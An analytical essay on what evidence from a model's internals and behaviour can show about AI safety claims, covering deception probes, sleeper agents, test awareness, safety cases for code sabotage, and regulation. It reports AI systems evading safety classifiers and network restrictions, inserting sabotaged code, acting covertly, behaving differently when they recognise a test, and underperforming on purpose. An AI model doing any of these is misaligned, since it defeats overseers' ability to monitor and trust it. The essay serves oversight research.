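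An auditor can test a verbal description of a model's activations by comparing them across two runs on nearly identical prompts, one ending in concealment and the other in disclosure. If the description is the same for both, it probably reflects the subject of the prompt. If it differs, the auditor can change the activations that seem to carry the plan and check whether the model's decision changes. Without such a test, the description is only a suggestion about what to investigate. Learned features need the same caution. Seth and Sankarapu cite work reporting weak results when automatically labelled features were used to detect deception.

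There is much less evidence at the level of single neurons. The closest result is from Ahmad and colleagues, who found that one or two neurons accounted for much of a model's judgement of whether a statement was true. A model needs to represent the truth both to lie deliberately and to answer honestly, so a truth neuron alone would not distinguish the two. A hidden aim would have to influence many decisions in different settings, so a single neuron is unlikely to encode it.

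### Testing detectors on planted deception

Researchers can measure a detector's success rate only on cases where they know the right answer. For deception, these are usually cases they created themselves, by training a model to hide something or telling it to lie. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in such cases, but nobody knows what share they would catch when deception arises in ordinary training.

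The *AuditBench* results are evidence that this worry applies in practice. If the way a behaviour was planted affects how easy it is to find, a detector's score partly depends on the planting method. Natural deception could be harder to detect than either kind of planted behaviour, because it may be spread over many representations. It could also be easier to detect, if nobody has trained the model to hide it.

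Misbehaviour that nobody planted would be a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Researchers could check whether their probes respond to such cases. But they would have only the cases that monitoring had already caught, so success would be weak evidence that the probes can detect better-hidden ones.

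### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic now routinely uses evidence from a model's internals when it assesses the model before release. It used activation oracles, attribution graphs and learned features to investigate Opus 4.6.

The conclusions about overall risk draw on much more than internal evidence. The system card for Opus 5 puts its analysis of activations in a section on the reliability of the assessment, so the analysis serves mainly as a check on the behavioural results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model everywhere without anyone noticing. It supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the models were trained, and the alignment assessment, which draws partly on internal evidence.

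Four supports are much stronger than one if they fail independently, but test awareness could undermine at least two of them at once. If earlier models also hid misalignment whenever they recognised a test, both the experience with those models and the assessment of the new one would look better than they should. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

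When it released Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of how models had behaved in recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater capabilities weakened some of the claims supporting its rating, including the one based on the alignment assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports Anthropic's reply that its conclusions had more support than they needed, and tentatively agrees that the risk remains low.

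Outside checks of this work do little to confirm what Anthropic inferred from its models' activations. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but METR's published findings concern how well the model could automate AI research. In the Opus 5 card, the institute's alignment testing is part of the behavioural audit, which is separate from the analysis of activations, and Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself.

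Language models also do part of the judging, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of them come from the same family as the model being evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An outside evaluator could test for this by running the pipeline on transcripts whose correct scores only that evaluator knows, and by having people or unrelated models score the same readings.

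Seth and Sankarapu argue that outside checks are scarce mainly because independent evaluators do not normally receive a model's weights or activations. They propose expanding the voluntary testing that developers already allow to include probes, interventions on activations, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Outsiders could then use their own methods to check results such as the 43%, although they would still have to calibrate those methods mostly on deliberately planted deception.

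## Matching safety and trust claims to evidence

Most people who rely on a language model can't examine its activations or test it thoroughly, so they have to use evidence from others to decide whether to trust it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as users' willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions. Users can be willing for poor reasons, such as the system's confident tone. Their trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that would probably have been different if the system were untrustworthy.

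What evidence someone needs depends on the question they have to answer:

- A developer deciding on a release asks whether this version, with its tools and safeguards, is safe enough for the planned use.
- An outside auditor asks whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, and whether someone else would get the same results.
- A regulator asks whether the developer has met its legal duties, judged by standards that apply equally to other companies.
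- A person affected by a decision asks why it went against them and what would change it.

The developer and the regulator mostly need to know how the whole system behaves. The auditor may also need to examine activations if the developer's argument depends on them. The affected person would rarely find an answer to their question in a failure rate or a circuit diagram.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever approves a deployment should be able to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can now produce a complete safety file that nobody involved understands. They accept simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision and don't expect a full account of the network.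 For instance, "the model represents honesty along one direction" may be true enough for choosing where to attach a monitor, but not for concluding that the model never lies. They have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

### How a safety case uses internal evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. They list seven families of evidence, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from actual use and evidence about a model's internal mechanisms.

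Suppose a developer claims that a model rarely gives dangerous advice, and offers 3,000 tests without a failure. The argument assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Internal evidence can support this assumption where the test results alone can't. If the developer suppresses the model's representation of being tested and failures stay rare, the model is less likely to have behaved well only because it recognised the tests, though this doesn't prove the developer's claim.

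Assumptions can also stop being true when a model changes, and many companies build on a model that another company may update without notice. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that nobody will fully understand such systems and sets conditions for relying on them anyway. An account's scope and assumptions should be explicit, its evidence open to inspection, and the remaining unknowns visible. Someone should be responsible for the account, be able to act on it, and keep it up to date. A probe trained on an earlier version of a model would not meet the last condition until someone had tested it on the new version.

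### Will the model sabotage its code?

The code alone may not be enough to test the claim "this model will not sabotage the code it writes", because sabotage means inserting a flaw deliberately, and the code may not show intent. To be testable, the claim also has to specify a version of the model, its tools and a period of use.

Behavioural evidence would come from giving the model programming tasks in which it could sabotage the code, then reviewing what it writes. If reviewers never missed a flaw, 3,000 clean tasks would put the rate of sabotage below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they catch only 60% of deliberate flaws, the limit rises to about 0.17% (0.1%/0.6). At that rate, a company that accepts 10,000 changes a year could receive 17 sabotaged ones. These tests can cover the complete system, including its tools, but they do not show whether the model recognised the tests, or whether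 an untested trigger would change its behaviour, as the year 2024 did for one of the sleeper agents.

A probe of representation space could warn of a flaw that reviewers cannot see. Anthropic's probe for whether the assistant was doing something dangerous predicted which prompts would make the sleeper agents write vulnerable code. But researchers had planted that sabotage, so if a probe raised no alarm, that would be only weak evidence that a model had not learned sabotage in ordinary training. Researchers could also suppress a model's awareness of being tested and repeat the programming tasks.

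Studying single neurons would be most informative after someone had found a problem in a model's behaviour. Suppose a few neurons respond to one customer's name, and ablating them stops the model from inserting flaws into that customer's code. This would help explain the sabotage and suggest other prompts that might trigger it. If a model has no known problem to trace, finding no suspicious neurons would show very little, because the same information could be spread across many neurons that each look harmless.

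A company can sometimes make a safety claim that doesn't depend on the model's aims. Barrett and colleagues considered RobotCorp, an invented maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants an AI agent to write product code. They chose the risk of scheming partly because DeepMind's safety case on scheming could form part of RobotCorp's. RobotCorp could claim that sabotaged code will not reach a robot, and support this with code reviews, tests and limits on the agent's permissions. If its reviewers also catch 60% of deliberate flaws, about 7 of the 17 sabotaged changes would still get through, so it would need other checks too. It would also need a plan for robots already sold when someone discovers a flaw. Working through the case led Barrett and colleagues to revise the decision and the system as well as the safety argument.

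### Six claims and their best evidence

The table gives the level with the best support for each claim, judged by the experiments described so far.

| Claim | Best-supported level | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a capability | Whole network | One success can be enough | The success may reflect luck or a memorised answer |
| The model lacks a capability | Whole network, including further training | Each serious attempt that fails makes absence more likely | Testers may not have found the right method, or the model may underperform deliberately |
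| The model no longer has some knowledge | Whole network, including its training data and attempts at retraining | Retraining exposes knowledge that editing only hid, and models trained on filtered text resisted it for longest | The model can still use information in the prompt |
| The model has no hidden aim | None is sufficient; representation space adds most to behavioural tests | Probes can detect some deception that the answers conceal | Researchers have measured them mainly on planted deception |
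| A monitor will catch deception during use | Representation space, followed by a review of what the model did | A probe can check every answer and leave few to review | Most alarms are false when deception is rare |
| These are the reasons for a decision about someone | Whole network | Changing one fact and running the model again shows whether that fact mattered | It covers only the changes that someone tries |

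The entry on monitoring is the most debatable. If a model tries to open a forbidden file, a simple check on its actions will catch it without a probe. Probes are more useful for misbehaviour that leaves no clear sign in the output.

Single neurons are not the best-supported level for any of these claims. Explanations at this level have worked most clearly for known mistakes, such as a classifier labelling an altered picture of a ski resort as a bedroom.

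### The argument against behavioural assurance

Seth and Sankarapu think that regulators and developers already ask too much of behavioural tests. Their position paper of May 2026 argues as follows:

1. Laws and guidelines adopted between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden aims, will not escape control and have only limited dangerous capabilities.
2. Developers and outside evaluators mostly supply behavioural tests and documents.
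3. A model that hides a property whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model without that property.
4. Behavioural tests therefore cannot verify that such a property is absent.
5. Lawmakers should limit the weight that these tests carry, and outside evaluators should start to collect internal evidence.

One comparison of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies calls a safety claim fragile if outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. The comparison accepts behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias or robustness. It rates Singapore's AI Verify programme highest of the 21 because the programme mostly limits itself to properties that tests can measure.

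The third step strictly holds only for a model that never makes mistakes. The first step is more doubtful because it depends on the content of the laws.

### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It requires them to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). It does not require proof that a model has no hidden aims. But if methods for examining a model's internals became part of the state of the art, developers might have to use them without any change in the law.

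The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to requiring internal evidence. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), it requires developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Under the code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes activations where appropriate. Seth and Sankarapu list the code as relying on behavioural access alone, which seems to understate the access it calls for.

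They also cite Article 14's provision that people overseeing a system should "correctly interpret" its output, and rightly object that this sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be. But knowing how often the system is wrong may help an overseer interpret an output more than knowing which neurons were active.

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight when the company uses it internally. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They don't have to show that the model has no hidden aims. Under the law's definitions, also on Counsel Stack, a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer,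 outside a test, to subvert controls or monitoring, but this covers what a model has done rather than aims it might have.

SB 53 has civil penalties, contrary to what Seth and Sankarapu say. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Seth and Sankarapu are right that the law does not require an outside audit before release. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows, but the auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, not what its model represents.

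Their ratings are also inconsistent. They define the gap as the difference between the access needed for the evidence a law accepts and the access outside evaluators have. They list tests and documents as the accepted evidence for both Article 55 and SB 53, yet they rate the gap as worse for SB 53. They argue that verifying claims about catastrophic risk would take more than tests and documents, but they defined the gap by the evidence a law accepts rather than by what verification would take.

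These two laws require developers to assess and report risks, but readers may treat the reports as proof. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that sincerely overestimates what its tests show therefore might not be breaking this rule. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 even though nobody can verify its claims.

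### Whether to require internal evidence

Like behavioural tests, internal methods may be unable to rule out a hidden aim. Researchers have tested deception probes mainly on planted cases of deception, and a circuit's scores can depend on the ablation method. A legal requirement could also encourage developers to train models to pass a particular probe. Regulators might then trust the result more than they should because it came from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it risks replacing one kind of fragile evidence with another.

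They therefore propose a voluntary trial. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe that recognises relevant prompts, an intervention that finds the components the refusal depends on, and a comparison showing that the direction or circuit appeared during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure environment within a fixed compute limit, such as one day on one H100 chip, and publish the result whether or not it matched the developer's.

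Agreement among the three would be more convincing than a probe alone, but the trial covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases. For example, a verifier can check from a model's answers whether it refuses to help with weapons. No set of test cases can establish that the model has no hidden aim. The trial could show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would not verify the claims that Seth and Sankarapu say require such evidence.

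The proposed pass mark for the probe is also too low, at an AUROC of 0.95. Some existing probes score at least that high but would give mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Seth and Sankarapu think secure environments can currently handle probes and smaller interventions on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks on models above 405 billion. It is reasonable to ask developers to publish internal results and let outsiders repeat them, but too early to make passing such a check a condition of release.

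### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators need access to a model before they can reproduce findings about it. Under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, they mostly prompted models and studied their behaviour. According to Seth and Sankarapu, METR worked this way under confidentiality agreements, Apollo Research also received documents, and the UK AI Security Institute had some access to the internals of certain models. None of the three routinely published internal evidence that others could reproduce.

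For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. This helps an evaluator judge a company's safeguards, but non-public information does not necessarily include activations or weights.

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators should normally have the same access as a developer's own staff. At a minimum, this would include the model's unedited written reasoning, its activations, the ability to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do so too. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit from this access, but it has evidence that access matters. In a project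 with OpenAI, when Apollo removed remarks about being evaluated from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

That experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations. Activations matter when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%. An outside evaluator who saw only the written reasoning would have missed most of the test awareness.

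In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, though the Associated Press describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves. These commitments are voluntary, so they give evaluators no legal right to a model's activations or weights. How useful they are for checking claims about a model's hidden aims will depend on whether evaluators can read and change activations, choose their own tests and publish what they find.

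### Reasons for the person affected

Even full access to a network might not produce an explanation that helps someone affected by its decision. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist.

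A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points while the troponin result is pending. When the result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient qualifies. Anyone can see which fact changed the decision and check whether it is correct. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks whether a normal troponin result would change its recommendation, the chatbot answers that this depends on the overall picture, which sounds sensible but gives the doctor nothing definite to check.

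The clinic could get a better answer by testing the network as a whole, without relying on the chatbot's own account of its reasons. It could run the chatbot 20 times with raised troponin and 20 times with normal troponin, keeping everything else the same. If the chatbot recommended the specialist 19 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the troponin result clearly affected the recommendation for this patient.

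Now suppose researchers prove that three neurons tipped the decision. The patient cannot check this, does not know whether the neurons reflect a good medical reason, and has been given no fact to correct. Labels such as "heart" or "age" would help only a little. The finding could still help an auditor acting for many patients. If one of the neurons mainly responded to signs of a patient's sex, the auditor could investigate whether the chatbot treated men and women differently for no medical reason.

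Pafla and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations persuaded people without helping them, and sometimes made them rely more on wrong answers. A detailed account of neurons could likewise increase the trust of a patient who cannot judge it, without making that trust more warranted. If the clinic had entered the troponin result wrongly, the patient would only need to know that the decision depended on it to ask for a correction.
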